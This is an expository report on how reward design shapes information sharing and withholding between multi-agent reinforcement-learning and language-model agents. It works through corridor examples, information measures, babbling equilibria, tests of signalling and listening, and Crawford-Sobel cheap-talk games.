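# Rewarding and penalising communication between reinforcement-learning agents

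## What does it mean for a learning agent to share or withhold information?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment returns a numerical reward, and a training procedure adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in future. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in one environment, and they rarely observe the same things. One warehouse robot may have a parcel's destination while another has the location of a blocked aisle. A language model that bargains for a buyer has access to the buyer's top price, but the seller's model does not. Information that one agent has and another lacks is called private information. Whether agents share it depends largely on the rewards their designers chose, often for some other purpose.

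### Two agents, two views of one game

The standard formal description is the partially observable stochastic game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) presents it alongside related single-agent models. The environment has a state, which may not be fully visible to any agent. At each step, every agent receives its own observation and picks an action. The state and the actions determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent then receives its own reward. An agent's policy is the rule, learned in training, that gives the probability of each action or message based only on what that agent has observed and done.

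A lone agent with a partial view can reduce its past to a set of beliefs about the state of the world and act just as well. Garrido-Merchán points out that these beliefs are not enough once there is a second agent, because what the second agent does next depends on a history that the first has never seen. Each agent therefore has a reason to take into account what the other knows.

The agents may have identical rewards, which makes them a team, or exactly opposed rewards, which makes them rivals. In a mixed-motive setting, their interests partly agree and partly conflict.

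We will use one small example throughout. Alice stands in the middle of a corridor with a door at each end. A prize is equally likely to be behind either door, and Alice knows which one. Bob doesn't know, and sees only what Alice does. He watches her first step, left or right, and then picks a door. Alice can turn back later if she set off the wrong way, but this wastes some time. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained agents like Alice and Bob in small grid worlds.

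How does Alice come to have a policy at all? A common method is the policy gradient. The policy is a function with adjustable numbers θ, such as the weights of a neural network. The agent plays an episode, and for each action it took the training procedure applies an update, here in the form known as REINFORCE, which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives in essentially these terms:

θ ← θ + η · G · ∇ log π(a | h)

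Here π(a | h) is the policy's probability of taking action a after history h, and the gradient ∇ log π(a | h) is the direction in which to move θ to make that action more likely. G is the reward that followed, usually with later reward counting a little less, and η is a small step size. The update makes the action more likely if G is positive and less likely if G is negative.

Suppose that when the prize is on the left, Alice's policy has a single parameter θ, and she steps left with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0, this probability is 0.5. Suppose she steps left and receives a reward of 1. The gradient at this point is 0.5, so with η = 1 the parameter rises to 0.5 and the probability of stepping left rises to about 0.62. If the reward were −1, the probability would fall to about 0.38. Training repeats this update many thousands of times, with much smaller changes to θ.

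The same calculation applies to language models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a model's policy as its probability distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training takes the change that would make the whole response more likely and multiplies it by the response's reward. This rule is the same whether the agent is taking a step towards a door or writing a word in a message.

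### How much a step gives away

Here, Alice shares information with Bob when something he can observe depends on what she knows, whether or not she intends it to. Information theory can be used to measure this dependence. *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (Witten, 2018) derives the quantities needed.

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

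H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and the unit is the bit. Entropy is zero when one value is certain. It is largest when all k values are equally likely, and then equals log₂ k. Before Alice moves, Bob faces two equally likely doors, so his uncertainty is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

Mutual information measures how much observing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

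H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after seeing Y, and H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. Mutual information is never negative, and is zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

Now let Alice step towards the correct door 90% of the time. Bob sees her step left. Since the doors were equally likely to begin with, he should now put 90% on the left door and 10% on the right. The uncertainty he has left is

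−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

and it is the same if she steps right. Her step has therefore carried 1 − 0.47 ≈ 0.53 bits. Engineers know the figure from another setting: MacKay (2003), in *Introduction to Information Theory*, gives 0.53 bits as the capacity of a communication line that flips one binary digit in ten. Bob's best guess is the door she stepped towards, and he is right 90% of the time.

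| How often Alice steps towards the prize | Bits her step carries | How often Bob's best guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.03 | 60% |
| 75% | 0.19 | 75% |
| 90% | 0.53 | 90% |
| 99% | 0.92 | 99% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.53 | 90% |

In the last row, Alice steps away from the prize nine times in ten. This informs Bob exactly as well as stepping towards it nine times in ten, provided he has learned her habit and reverses it, so consistently misleading him is a way of informing him. To withhold information, Alice has to behave in the same way wherever the prize is, for example by tossing a coin or always stepping left, so that her step gives Bob no information about where it is.

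The third quantity makes this exact. The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

It is zero only when the two are identical, and it is not symmetric: the distance from P to Q generally differs from the distance from Q to P. Strouse and colleagues use it to rewrite the information in an agent's actions. Take Alice's policy for a given goal and compare it with her average policy over all goals, a kind of habit she would show if she did not know the goal. The mutual information is the average KL divergence of the first from the second. In the example, when the prize is on the left she steps left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, while her average policy is an even split. So

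0.9 log₂ (0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂ (0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53

as before. This form is handy in training, because the procedure can compute the divergence at each step from Alice's own policy, without any model of Bob.

Some care is needed in reading bits as a measure of what Bob can do. With even doors the bits and his accuracy rise together, as the table shows, though far from in proportion: halfway from chance to certainty, Alice's step carries less than a fifth of a bit. With uneven doors they can come apart. Suppose the prize is on the left 95% of the time, and Alice still steps the right way 90% of the time. If Bob sees her step right, the chance that the prize is on the right climbs from 5% to about 32%, and he should still pick the left door. Her step carries about 0.12 bits, and it does not improve his guessing at all. (It would help him if he could act on a hunch, say by hedging a bet.)

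The number of bits also doesn't show whether Bob can use the information. Strouse and colleagues treat the measure as an upper bound, since a Bob with limited computing power may fail to decode what Alice's behaviour reveals. The measure gives a useful guarantee when it is zero, because then no observer of that behaviour, however capable, can guess better than chance.

The information that Alice leaks through each step adds up. If she took three steps, each independently towards the prize with probability 0.9, Bob could follow the majority and be wrong only about 3% of the time. MacKay calculates the same error rate for sending a digit three times over the same noisy line.

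### Routes from one agent to another

So far Bob has learned from Alice's steps, but the designer may also provide a message channel, a dedicated means of sending symbols or text. In the usual order of events, described in *Learning what to say and how precisely* (2025), each agent composes a message from its private observation and broadcasts it. Each receiver then adds the messages it gets to its own observation before choosing an action. When small networks are trained from scratch, the symbols start out with no meaning, as Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) stress in their survey, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*. The symbols can gain meaning only through play. Agents built on language models start with a language. One practical attraction, according to *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), is that a human supervisor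 can read their messages without decoding them first.

The second route is through visible actions, as in the corridor example. Alice's step both moves her closer to a door and gives Bob information, and the best step for one purpose may be a poor one for the other. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of 29 papers, gives this as a reason why agents that rely on such signals often do worse than agents with explicit messages.

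Agents can also share information through traces they leave in the environment. Wittner compares this to ants coordinating by laying down pheromones. If Alice leaves a door ajar, Bob can learn from it after she has gone. Traces are ambiguous, because Bob has to work out whether Alice left the door open as a sign or merely failed to close it. There is also no sharp boundary between traces and visible actions. Someone watching a robot arm may see its position but not the forces at its joints, and then they learn from the arm's positions rather than directly from its actions.

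In this report, an unintended channel is anything observable, other than the message channel, through which one agent's behaviour informs another. Actions and traces are both unintended channels. The designer doesn't have to build or permit them, which is convenient when agents work as a team but a problem when the designer wants an agent to keep a secret.

### What a designer may want, and what a designer can change

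The case for sharing information is simplest between teammates, but how much sharing helps still varies a good deal. Garrido-Merchán describes a different two-door problem, in which a victim is behind one of two doors and each of two rescuers gets a private hint that is right 80% of the time. Together they score 10 if both enter the right door and −10 if both enter the wrong one, and they lose 20 if they split up. If they can't compare hints, the best they can do is agree on a door beforehand and ignore the hints, for an average score of 0. A planner who saw both hints would average 6. But if the penalty for splitting up is only 2, each rescuer can follow its own hint and they average 5.36, so pooling the hints adds only 0.64. The hints are equally accurate in both versions, so the difference comes from the penalty for failing to coordinate.

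The audience can also be human. Strouse and colleagues suggest that people will find an agent easier to predict and explain if its behaviour reveals its goal.

If Alice and Bob instead race for the prize and Bob is faster, any information she gives him lowers her chance of winning. Garrido-Merchán notes that an agent may rationally give up immediate reward to avoid revealing what it knows. Privacy is a reason to withhold information even when nobody is competing. A clinic's scheduling agent may need to agree a time with an employer's agent without disclosing the patient's diagnosis. It has to be careful about its actions as well as its messages, because a booking in the oncology wing would reveal the diagnosis. Here the designer wants the agent to share some facts and withhold others in a single conversation with one listener.

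A designer can get agents to share or withhold information in broadly three ways: the task reward, an extra term in the training objective, and the rules of the communication channel.

Suppose Alice can send Bob a symbol before he chooses a door. If her task reward doesn't depend on what Bob does, and she receives no penalty for sending the symbol, the updates to her message probabilities cancel out over many episodes. A symbol becomes slightly more likely when a high reward happens to follow it and slightly less likely when a low one does, so the symbols don't acquire meaning. If she is instead rewarded when Bob opens the right door, the symbols that led him there become more likely. When sending a message carries no penalty, the message affects the sender's reward only through what the listener does. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk if they are also non-binding and unverifiable.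 Rewarding Alice for Bob's choice therefore works only if Bob has begun to respond to her symbols, and he has no reason to respond until they mean something.

The extra term works on information directly. The designer trains Alice on

J = E[r] + β · I

where E[r] is her expected task reward, I is the mutual information between the prize's location and her behaviour, and β is a weight. This is an information regulariser: a positive β pays her for revealing, a negative one charges her for it. Say that a first step the wrong way costs Alice 0.1 in wasted time, and that the designer charges 0.1 for each bit (β = −0.1). Without the charge she would always step towards the prize and give away the full bit. With it, a little calculus shows that her best policy is to step towards the prize two times in three, which gives away about 0.08 bits. If c is the cost of a wrong step and b the charge per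 bit, the best odds of a right step to a wrong one are 2^(c/b) to 1. A heavier charge brings her closer to a coin toss, but no finite charge takes her all the way there so long as wrong steps cost something. Bonuses need not be for information, either: a designer can also pay an agent for changing what other agents do.

Finally, the designer sets the rules of the channel: whether there is one, who hears whom, how many symbols a message may contain and whether sending is penalised. Limiting the number of symbols sets an upper bound on the bits a message can carry. One symbol from an alphabet of two can carry at most 1 bit, which is all Bob needs with two doors. With eight equally likely doors he would need 3 bits, and a 1-bit message would at best narrow the choice to four. This limit applies only to the message channel. If Bob can see Alice, her steps can still inform him even when she cannot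 send any symbols.

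## Do agents with a shared reward learn to communicate, and how can one tell?

Alice can send Bob one of two symbols, A or B, before he picks a door, and both get a reward of 1 if he finds the prize and 0 if he doesn't. Their interests now coincide, and even the simplest code would earn them the full reward every time, but they have to find one by trial and error.

### Why babbling can last

Say that Alice sends A with probability ½ + x when the prize is on the left and ½ − x when it is on the right. Bob opens the left door with probability ½ + y after an A and ½ − y after a B. He then finds the prize with probability

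½ + 2xy

The code is perfect at x = y = ½ and at x = y = −½, where the symbols are swapped. At x = y = 0, Alice's symbols are random, Bob ignores them, and he is right half the time. A small increase in x raises Bob's chance of being right at a rate of 2y, and a small increase in y raises it at a rate of 2x. Both rates are zero at x = y = 0, so neither agent can do better by changing alone. This is a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them.

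With even doors the equilibrium is fragile. If chance pushes x and y slightly above zero together, each makes the other worth increasing, and the code grows. But Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some tasks offer no such escape. If there is a single best thing to do without messages, a listener should go on doing it when the messages are only slightly informative. Suppose the prize is on the left 70% of the time. Without help, Bob should always open the left door. A B should change his mind only if it makes the right door the likelier one, which requires

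0.3 (½ + x) > 0.7 (½ − x), or x > 0.2

Bob would gain nothing by listening unless Alice sent the correct symbol more than 70% of the time, and she has no reason to send it until he listens.

Exploration bonuses make this worse. Training procedures often add a small reward for the entropy of an agent's choices, so that it keeps trying alternatives. Near babbling in the 70/30 game, Alice's symbols have no effect on the main reward, so the bonus is the only steady influence on them, and a bonus of any size pushes them back towards equal probabilities. When the doors are equally likely, a weak code can still grow, but only if the bonus is below about 0.35 per bit for each agent. Above that, becoming more predictable loses both agents more in bonus than it gains them in reward.

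Eccles and colleagues tested the argument in a game simple enough for them to calculate how much each agent could gain. A speaker sees one handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols. A listener sees another digit and has to name the sum of the two, and both receive a reward of 1 if the answer is right. In 50 runs with REINFORCE, no pair learned to communicate. The final reward averaged 0.1, which is what a listener gets by guessing the speaker's digit. During training, they periodically calculated how much an ideal listener could gain from the speaker's current symbols, and how much an ideal speaker could gain from the current listener. Both figures stayed low throughout.

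Agents sometimes do learn to communicate from a shared reward alone. In their second game, Treasure Hunt, one agent can easily find treasure at the bottom of a tunnel but can never reach it, while the other can reach it but has to search. In this game, 14 of 50 runs with a message channel did better than any run without one. Adding bonuses for signalling and listening raised the success rate in both games.

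### Learning from reward alone, and through the channel

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) had already encountered the same difficulty, which researchers now call the joint exploration problem, in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The agents have to discover by chance, at the same time, how to send useful messages and how to interpret them, because training discourages the sender from repeating a useful message that the receiver misreads.

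Their first method, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), trains agents using reward alone. Each agent has a neural network that remembers the episode and estimates the future reward to expect from each action and each message. The agent picks the action and message with the highest estimates, except 5% of the time, when it picks at random. Training treats the other agents as part of the environment. In one variant, all the agents run copies of a single network, so how they send messages and how they interpret them change together.

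The second method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), replaces the discrete symbol during training with a real number, which passes directly from the sender's network to the receiver's. The training procedure can calculate how the receiver's error would change if the number were slightly higher or lower, and it adjusts the sender to reduce that error. After training, the sender transmits a 1 if its number is positive and a 0 otherwise. The researchers had to add random noise to the numbers during training. The noise pushed the messages into two well-separated groups, which stayed distinct after rounding.

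One of the tasks was an old riddle. Each day a warden picks a prisoner at random and takes him to a room containing only a light switch, which he can use to leave a one-bit message for the next visitor. He may also announce that every prisoner has now been in the room. If he is right they all go free, and if he is wrong they all die. With three prisoners, RIAL and DIAL both found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes, whether or not the agents shared a network. The DIAL agents used the switch to record whether one or two prisoners had already visited. With four prisoners, RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than agents that could not communicate.

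In another task, two agents each see a handwritten digit, send one bit per step, and have to name the other's digit at the fifth step. Only four bits arrive in time, so the agents need to encode the ten digits in binary across several messages. DIAL with a shared network learned such a code, but RIAL failed to learn.

Foerster and colleagues trace the gap to rewards that cancel out. In a simplified game, the team scores +1 or −1, depending on how the receiver's action fits what the two agents saw. Before the agents share a code, +1 and −1 follow every message equally often, so the average update to the sender is zero whatever it sends. (Alice is in the same position when y = 0.) The correction that DIAL passes back to the sender also depends on what the receiver saw and did, so it does not average out to zero.

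DIAL works only if one training procedure has access to both networks and can pass corrections from one to the other. Foerster and colleagues have in mind cases such as a group of robots learning in a simulator. The method would not suit agents that separate companies train independently. Eccles and colleagues object that it effectively treats several agents as one. This seems right, because DIAL avoids the joint exploration problem by no longer having two independent learners.

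### A code need not be a language

Agents that do learn to communicate may develop a strange code. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), Kottur, Moura and colleagues gave one agent an object, such as a green dotted square, from a set of 64 that differed in colour, style and shape. A second agent had to find out two of the object's attributes, such as its colour and style. For two rounds, the second agent asked and the first answered, one symbol at a time. The second agent then named the two attributes, and both agents received a reward of 1 if it was right and −10 if it was wrong.

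The agents reached 100% accuracy on the training objects in every version of the game. When both agents had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pairs of symbols. New objects had no such pairs, and on objects held back from training the questioner got both attributes right only 25.6% of the time. Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabularies to three symbols for questions and twelve for answers, just enough to name every attribute and every value. The second answer could then be understood only together with the first, and accuracy on new objects was 38.5%. Individual symbols had consistent meanings only when the answerer had four symbols and lost its memory between rounds. Accuracy on new objects then rose to 74.4%.

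In the codebook version, the questioner sent its symbols and the team scored perfectly, but the questions contributed almost nothing. A perfect score therefore shows that some information got through, but not which messages carried it.

### Information worth sending

Communication also needs a receiver that lacks some information. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (Montes-Gonzalez, October 2026) directly varied what the receiver lacked. Two simulated e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, have to find a patch of food that they can detect only by driving over it. Each can emit a one-bit signal, and the other perceives the direction it comes from.

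Montes-Gonzalez evolved the robots' controllers rather than using reinforcement learning. A genetic algorithm kept and recombined the best of 48 controllers over 150 generations. Both robots in a pair ran the same controller, and its score was the average fraction of time they spent on the food. Their interests therefore coincided, as they do under a shared reward.

In one run the robots also had a compass that pointed to the food. They spent 93% of their time on the food, and signalling died out by generation 90. Without the compass, signalling arose in two of three runs. In the first, the robots signalled 96% of the time on the food and 1% of the time off it. In the third, they signalled almost constantly while searching and somewhat less on the food, like a beacon for the partner. The robots in the second run never signalled, and scored about as well as the others.

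Montes-Gonzalez then evolved three new pairs in a larger arena, where searching alone is harder. Again two of the three signalled. The pair with a food signal now did clearly better than the silent pair, scoring 0.551 against 0.387, but the beacon pair scored only 0.229. The compass result comes from a single run, and three runs per condition are too few to estimate how often signalling arises. Still, the results fit the argument about babbling, since the signal disappeared once the receiver could get the information elsewhere, and a pair could end up silent even when a signal would have helped.

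### Signalling without listening

So far, the main evidence of communication has been a higher score. To measure communication more finely, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguished two conditions in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend on what it observes or does, and positive listening if its behaviour depends on the messages it receives. Communication requires positive signalling by the sender and positive listening by the receiver.

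Most measures in use at the time captured only signalling. Speaker consistency is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. Context independence measures how closely individual symbols match individual concepts, such as colours, so it penalises synonyms. Some researchers reported the entropy of the messages, which is of doubtful use because an agent that always sends the same symbol produces low-entropy messages that convey nothing. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications, still found the many metrics hard to organise and the results hard to compare.

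The mutual information between Alice's message and Bob's action over many episodes is an obvious measure of listening, but it can miss listening entirely. Suppose the door buttons are wired the wrong way round in half the episodes, and Bob can see when they are. He follows Alice's symbols perfectly, so after an A he presses the left button in normal episodes and the right button in the others. Over all episodes, each symbol precedes each button equally often, so the mutual information is zero.

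Lowe and colleagues therefore hold the situation fixed and vary the message. They call their measure the causal influence of communication (CIC). Mul, Bouchacourt and Bruni (2019), in *Mastering emergent language*, write it as

CIC = (1/|T|) Σₜ Σₘ Σₐ pₜ(a, m) log [pₜ(a, m) / (pₜ(a) pₜ(m))]

Here T is a set of test situations and pₜ(m) is the probability of message m in situation t. Multiplying pₜ(m) by the receiver's probability of action a given m yields pₜ(a, m), and summing pₜ(a, m) over the messages yields pₜ(a). The experimenter finds the receiver's probabilities by feeding it each possible message in turn and leaving everything else unchanged. CIC is then the mutual information between message and action in each situation, averaged over the situations. If Alice's two symbols are equally likely and 90% of the time Bob opens the door she indicates, CIC is 0.53 bits, with or without the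 crossed wires, and it is zero if he ignores her.

A reliable Alice always sends A when she knows that the prize is on the left. If pₜ(m) is her probability of sending m in exactly that situation, only A has any weight, and the formula gives zero however much Bob's action depends on her message. Giving all messages equal weight avoids this, as does defining the situation by what Bob can see, so that both messages are still possible.

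For messages with delayed effects, Eccles and colleagues compare the receiver's policy given its whole history, x, with its average policy given the same history without the messages, x′:

CIC(x) = KL(π(a | x) ‖ π̄(a | x′))

This has the same form as the comparison of Alice's policy with her habit, but applies to the listener.

The experiment by Lowe and colleagues shows why both conditions matter. Two agents play matrix games, in which each agent's payoff depends on the actions both choose. Each agent has its own payoffs, drawn at random every round, so the setting is mixed-motive rather than shared-reward. Both agents see all the payoffs, and each sends a symbol before acting.

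In games with two actions, speaker consistency reached about 0.2, against 0.001 for random messages. The agents seemed to be announcing what they would do. The researchers then repeated the training with a scrambled channel, replacing every symbol with a random one before it arrived. No message could now affect anybody, and speaker consistency was still about 0.2. The causal measure agreed that nobody was listening. In 89.3% of the games with two actions, CIC was within 2% of its lowest possible value, and with eight actions the share was 99.9%. (Their published values have a floor at the logarithm of the number of messages, 1.386 for four, where the formula above gives zero.)

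The cause was the network's design, in which each agent chose its action and its message from the same internal layer. Training organised that layer around the coming action, so the messages came to match the action even when the researchers did not train the message part. With separate networks for acting and messaging, speaker consistency fell to 0.03 in the smallest games. The messages also added little information, much as with the robots that had a compass. A network trained to predict the opponent's action did about as well without the message, because it could already infer the action from the payoffs. Lowe and colleagues suspect that the effect could appear wherever actions and messages share layers, which is a common design, and the explanation does not require the agents to have conflicting interests.

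### Removing messages and replacing them

A simple test of listening is to cut the channel after training and see whether the reward falls. Lowe and colleagues regard such a fall as weak evidence. A network that has always received messages may fail when they stop because the silence is unfamiliar, even if the messages contained nothing useful. The e-puck study shows this difficulty. Montes-Gonzalez ran each pair from the small arena with its signal intact, with the signal off, and with signals that arrived at the usual times but from random directions.

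| Behaviour that evolved | Signal intact | Signal off | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food signal | 0.588 | 0.460 | 0.353 |
| No signalling | 0.574 | 0.571 | 0.566 |
| Beacon | 0.600 | 0.103 | 0.203 |

Random directions cut the score by two thirds, even though they leave the beacon signal in place and destroy only what it conveys about the partner's position. This is better evidence of the beacon's value as information than the "off" column, where it appears to be by far the most valuable signal. The beacon was on nearly all the time, so the controllers had evolved with an almost constant input, and removing it may have disrupted them for reasons unrelated to information. For the pair with the food signal, the score was lower with a false direction than with none.

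Comparing rewards is safer if the experimenter trains one set of agents with a channel and another without it from the start, as Lowe and colleagues recommend. A higher reward with the channel then shows that it helped. Equal rewards do not rule out communication, because agents without a channel may earn the same reward in another way. In the small arena, the silent robots did as well as the signalling ones, even though the signalling ones depended on their signals.

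Altering a message can also show what it means to the receiver. In a typical successful run of Treasure Hunt, one symbol meant treasure in the rightmost tunnel about 75% of the time. When Eccles and colleagues overrode the channel to send that symbol continuously, the collector arrived near the bottom of that tunnel in about 36 steps, compared with about 101 with unaltered messages.

Low causal influence of communication (CIC) doesn't always mean that communication has failed. Mul and colleagues paired an experienced guide with a new learner in a grid world, and used imitation of an expert instead of reinforcement learning. The guide's two-symbol messages considerably sped up the learner's progress. CIC tended to fall as the learner improved, presumably because it needed the advice less. Measuring CIC only at the end of training would have understated how much the messages had helped.

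### Do the measures work for language models?

Language-model agents start with a common language and a habit of responding to what they read, so they avoid much of the joint exploration problem. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) tested 13 models in groups of five on a set of functions that they could query only a few times. The agents knew that a message board was available, but they were not instructed to use it or told anything about other agents. The main finding was that they used it voluntarily. To test separately whether the board improved performance, the study compared these groups with agents that had no board.

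The distinction between signalling and listening also applies to agents built on language models. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) told agents built on four models to exchange lists of ten numbers before playing simple two-player games. They gave the numbers no meaning. The messages were far from random. In one game, the number 5 made up 65% of what GPT-4o sent in single rounds. But 5 was also the top payoff, which both players already knew, and a pattern in the messages doesn't show that they affect what the receiver does. The researchers therefore measured the mutual information between each agent's action and the most common number it had received, and compared this with the result after shuffling messages between runs. In single rounds, actions depended on numbers that another agent had produced, but not on random numbers that the researchers inserted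 in the same format.

This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence of listening. Each agent also saw its own numbers before acting, so where the second agent echoed the first, the first agent's action might have depended on its own message rather than the one it received. Replacing the received numbers while holding everything else fixed would show whether the agents' actions depended on them.

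The effect of removing a message is even harder to interpret with language models, because any extra text in a prompt can change the output. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) replayed decisions from repeated games with different text in place of the partner's latest message. Meaningless filler formatted like a message from the partner made every model more likely to switch actions between rounds. Comparing a message with no message therefore mixes the effect of the content with the effect of having a message at all.

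Zhang and Emu (2026) separate these effects in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* They studied two sizes of the language model Qwen3 in a system where one agent passes its internal numerical state to another instead of text. They adapted positive signalling, positive listening and CIC to this channel, and added a measure of usefulness. The receiver answers each question with the real message, with no message, and with a message the sender produced for a different question. Comparing the real message with the mismatched one isolates the effect of content, because the mismatched message has the right form but the wrong information. The table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on GSM8K (arithmetic problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems).

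| Model and test | Real message against none | Part due to having any message | Part due to the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the first row, the message's content helped, but the disturbance of receiving a message cancelled the benefit, so simply removing the channel would show almost no effect. In the last row, most of the gain from the channel remained when the message was about a different question. The samples are small, between 40 and 100 questions, and the content effect for the larger model on MATH-500 could be zero.

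Two further results from Zhang and Emu limit what one can conclude from the older measures. On GSM8K, the smaller model did about as well with a message it had generated itself, so the usefulness of a message's content did not prove that a second agent was useful. The amount by which a message changed the receiver's predictions also did not track the gain in accuracy. Large changes sometimes brought no benefit, and small ones sometimes brought a clear benefit. CIC still measures influence in these models, but a message's influence does not reliably indicate its usefulness.

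A more informative test is to change one fact in the message and check whether the answer changes accordingly. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) did this with agents that exchange internal states. On an artificial task, accuracy was 8.6% without a message, 72.9% with the right message and 9.3% with a message from another example. When the experimenters replaced the sender's fact, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases, and in 72.9% it gave the answer that the new fact implied. On natural questions, accuracy rose less, from 72.6% to 80.8%, and it was lower with wrong content than with no message.

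When a team of agents fails, it also matters where the information was lost. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes three failures: the message format cannot hold what the receiver needs, the sender does not pick out the relevant evidence, or the receiver uses it incorrectly. Its tasks have known probabilities, so the researchers can calculate the best possible joint prediction and attribute a shortfall to one of these failures. Positive signalling and positive listening are coarser measures, because a team can show both even if the sender reports irrelevant facts or the receiver misreads the message.

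The value of a message also depends on what the receiver already has, as it did for the robots. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) held fixed everything that happened before a message was delivered, then compared what a language-model agent did with and without the message. Across versions of four models, the effect differed sharply between tasks where the agent lacked a step that only another agent could supply and tasks it could manage alone. Messages were neither always harmful nor always protective. The tasks were artificial and each involved a single action, so the results do not show how often messages help or harm in deployed systems.

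## What happens to communication when the agents' interests differ?

Suppose Alice's designer now rewards her when Bob opens the wrong door. She would gain by reversing any code that helps Bob, and he would then gain by reversing his reading of it. As before, Bob finds the prize with probability ½ + 2xy, where x measures how far Alice's symbols favour the correct door and y how far Bob follows them. Bob gains by moving y towards the sign of x, and Alice gains by moving x away from the sign of y. The only equilibrium is babbling, where x and y are both zero, but if both agents learn in small steps, x and y circle it without settling. Alice's symbols usually carry some information, but over a full circle Bob finds the prize only half the time, as he would if she sent nothing.

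The agents' interests are completely opposed here, but most disagreements are only partial conflicts. A buyer and a seller, for example, want different prices, but both lose if the deal falls through. Studying partial conflict requires a game in which Bob's choice can be slightly wrong.

### A game with adjustable conflict

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published such a game in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In a corridor version, the prize lies at a point x, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (the left end) to 1 (the right end). Alice sees x and sends Bob a message, and Bob then walks to a point y. Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, give the payoffs as

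Bob: −(y − x)²

Alice: −(y − x − b)²

Bob does best by stopping at the prize, while Alice does best if he stops a distance b, called her bias, to the right of it. Her messages are cheap talk, meaning that neither agent's payoff depends directly on them.

Alice's reports cannot stay both exact and honest. Suppose b = 0.1 and Bob believes whatever position Alice reports. If the prize is at 0.5, she reports 0.6, and he stops exactly where she wants him to. If he learns to subtract 0.1 from her reports, she does best by adding 0.2. Her exaggeration and his correction keep growing until her reports reach the end of the corridor.

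A vaguer code can survive. Let Alice say only "left" when the prize is below some cut a, and "right" when it is above. Bob's best stopping point is the average position that each message implies, a/2 after "left" and (1 + a)/2 after "right". With the prize exactly at the cut, Alice must be indifferent between the two messages, or she would gain by moving the cut. Her best point, a + b, therefore has to lie midway between Bob's two stopping points:

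a + b = ½ [a/2 + (1 + a)/2]

which gives

a = ½ − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the cut is at 0.3, and Bob stops at 0.15 or 0.65. When the prize is at 0.3, Alice's best point is 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both stops. When the prize is at 0.25, her best point is 0.35. She would like Bob to go further right than 0.15, but "right" would send him 0.3 past her best point, while "left" leaves him 0.2 short of it, so she says "left". She reports honestly because, with only two messages, she cannot exaggerate by a small amount.

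The same condition applies at every cut if there are more messages. It makes each segment of the corridor longer by 4b than the segment to its left, and N segments fit only if

2bN(N − 1) < 1

With b = 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so an equilibrium can have at most two messages. Once the bias reaches 0.25, even two are impossible and babbling is the only equilibrium. Babbling is also an equilibrium at every smaller bias.

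The bias hurts Alice as well as Bob. If she babbles, Bob stops in the middle and his average squared error is 1/12 (about 0.083). The two-message code cuts this to 0.031. Alice's average loss is always Bob's plus b², so it falls from 0.093 to 0.041. If Bob knew the prize's exact position, her loss would be 0.010. She would therefore do better if she could commit to telling the truth.

### Mixing the rewards

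A designer who sets Alice's reward can reduce the conflict directly. Let her reward give weight w to Bob's payoff and 1 − w to her own:

−(1 − w)(y − x − b)² − w(y − x)²

Multiplying out and regrouping turns this into

−(y − x − (1 − w)b)² − w(1 − w)b²

The second term is constant whatever the agents do. The first is Alice's original payoff with a bias of (1 − w)b in place of b. With b = 0.1 and w = 0.5, the bias falls to 0.05, and a third message becomes possible because 2 × 0.05 × 3 × 2 = 0.6 is below 1. The cuts are then at about 0.13 and 0.47. The table shows the most informative equilibrium as w rises. Its last column shows how much the messages reduce Bob's loss compared with babbling.

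| Weight on Bob's payoff (w) | Remaining bias | Most messages | Bits per message | Share of Bob's loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.88 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 3 | 1.40 | 81% |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 5 | 2.06 | 92% |
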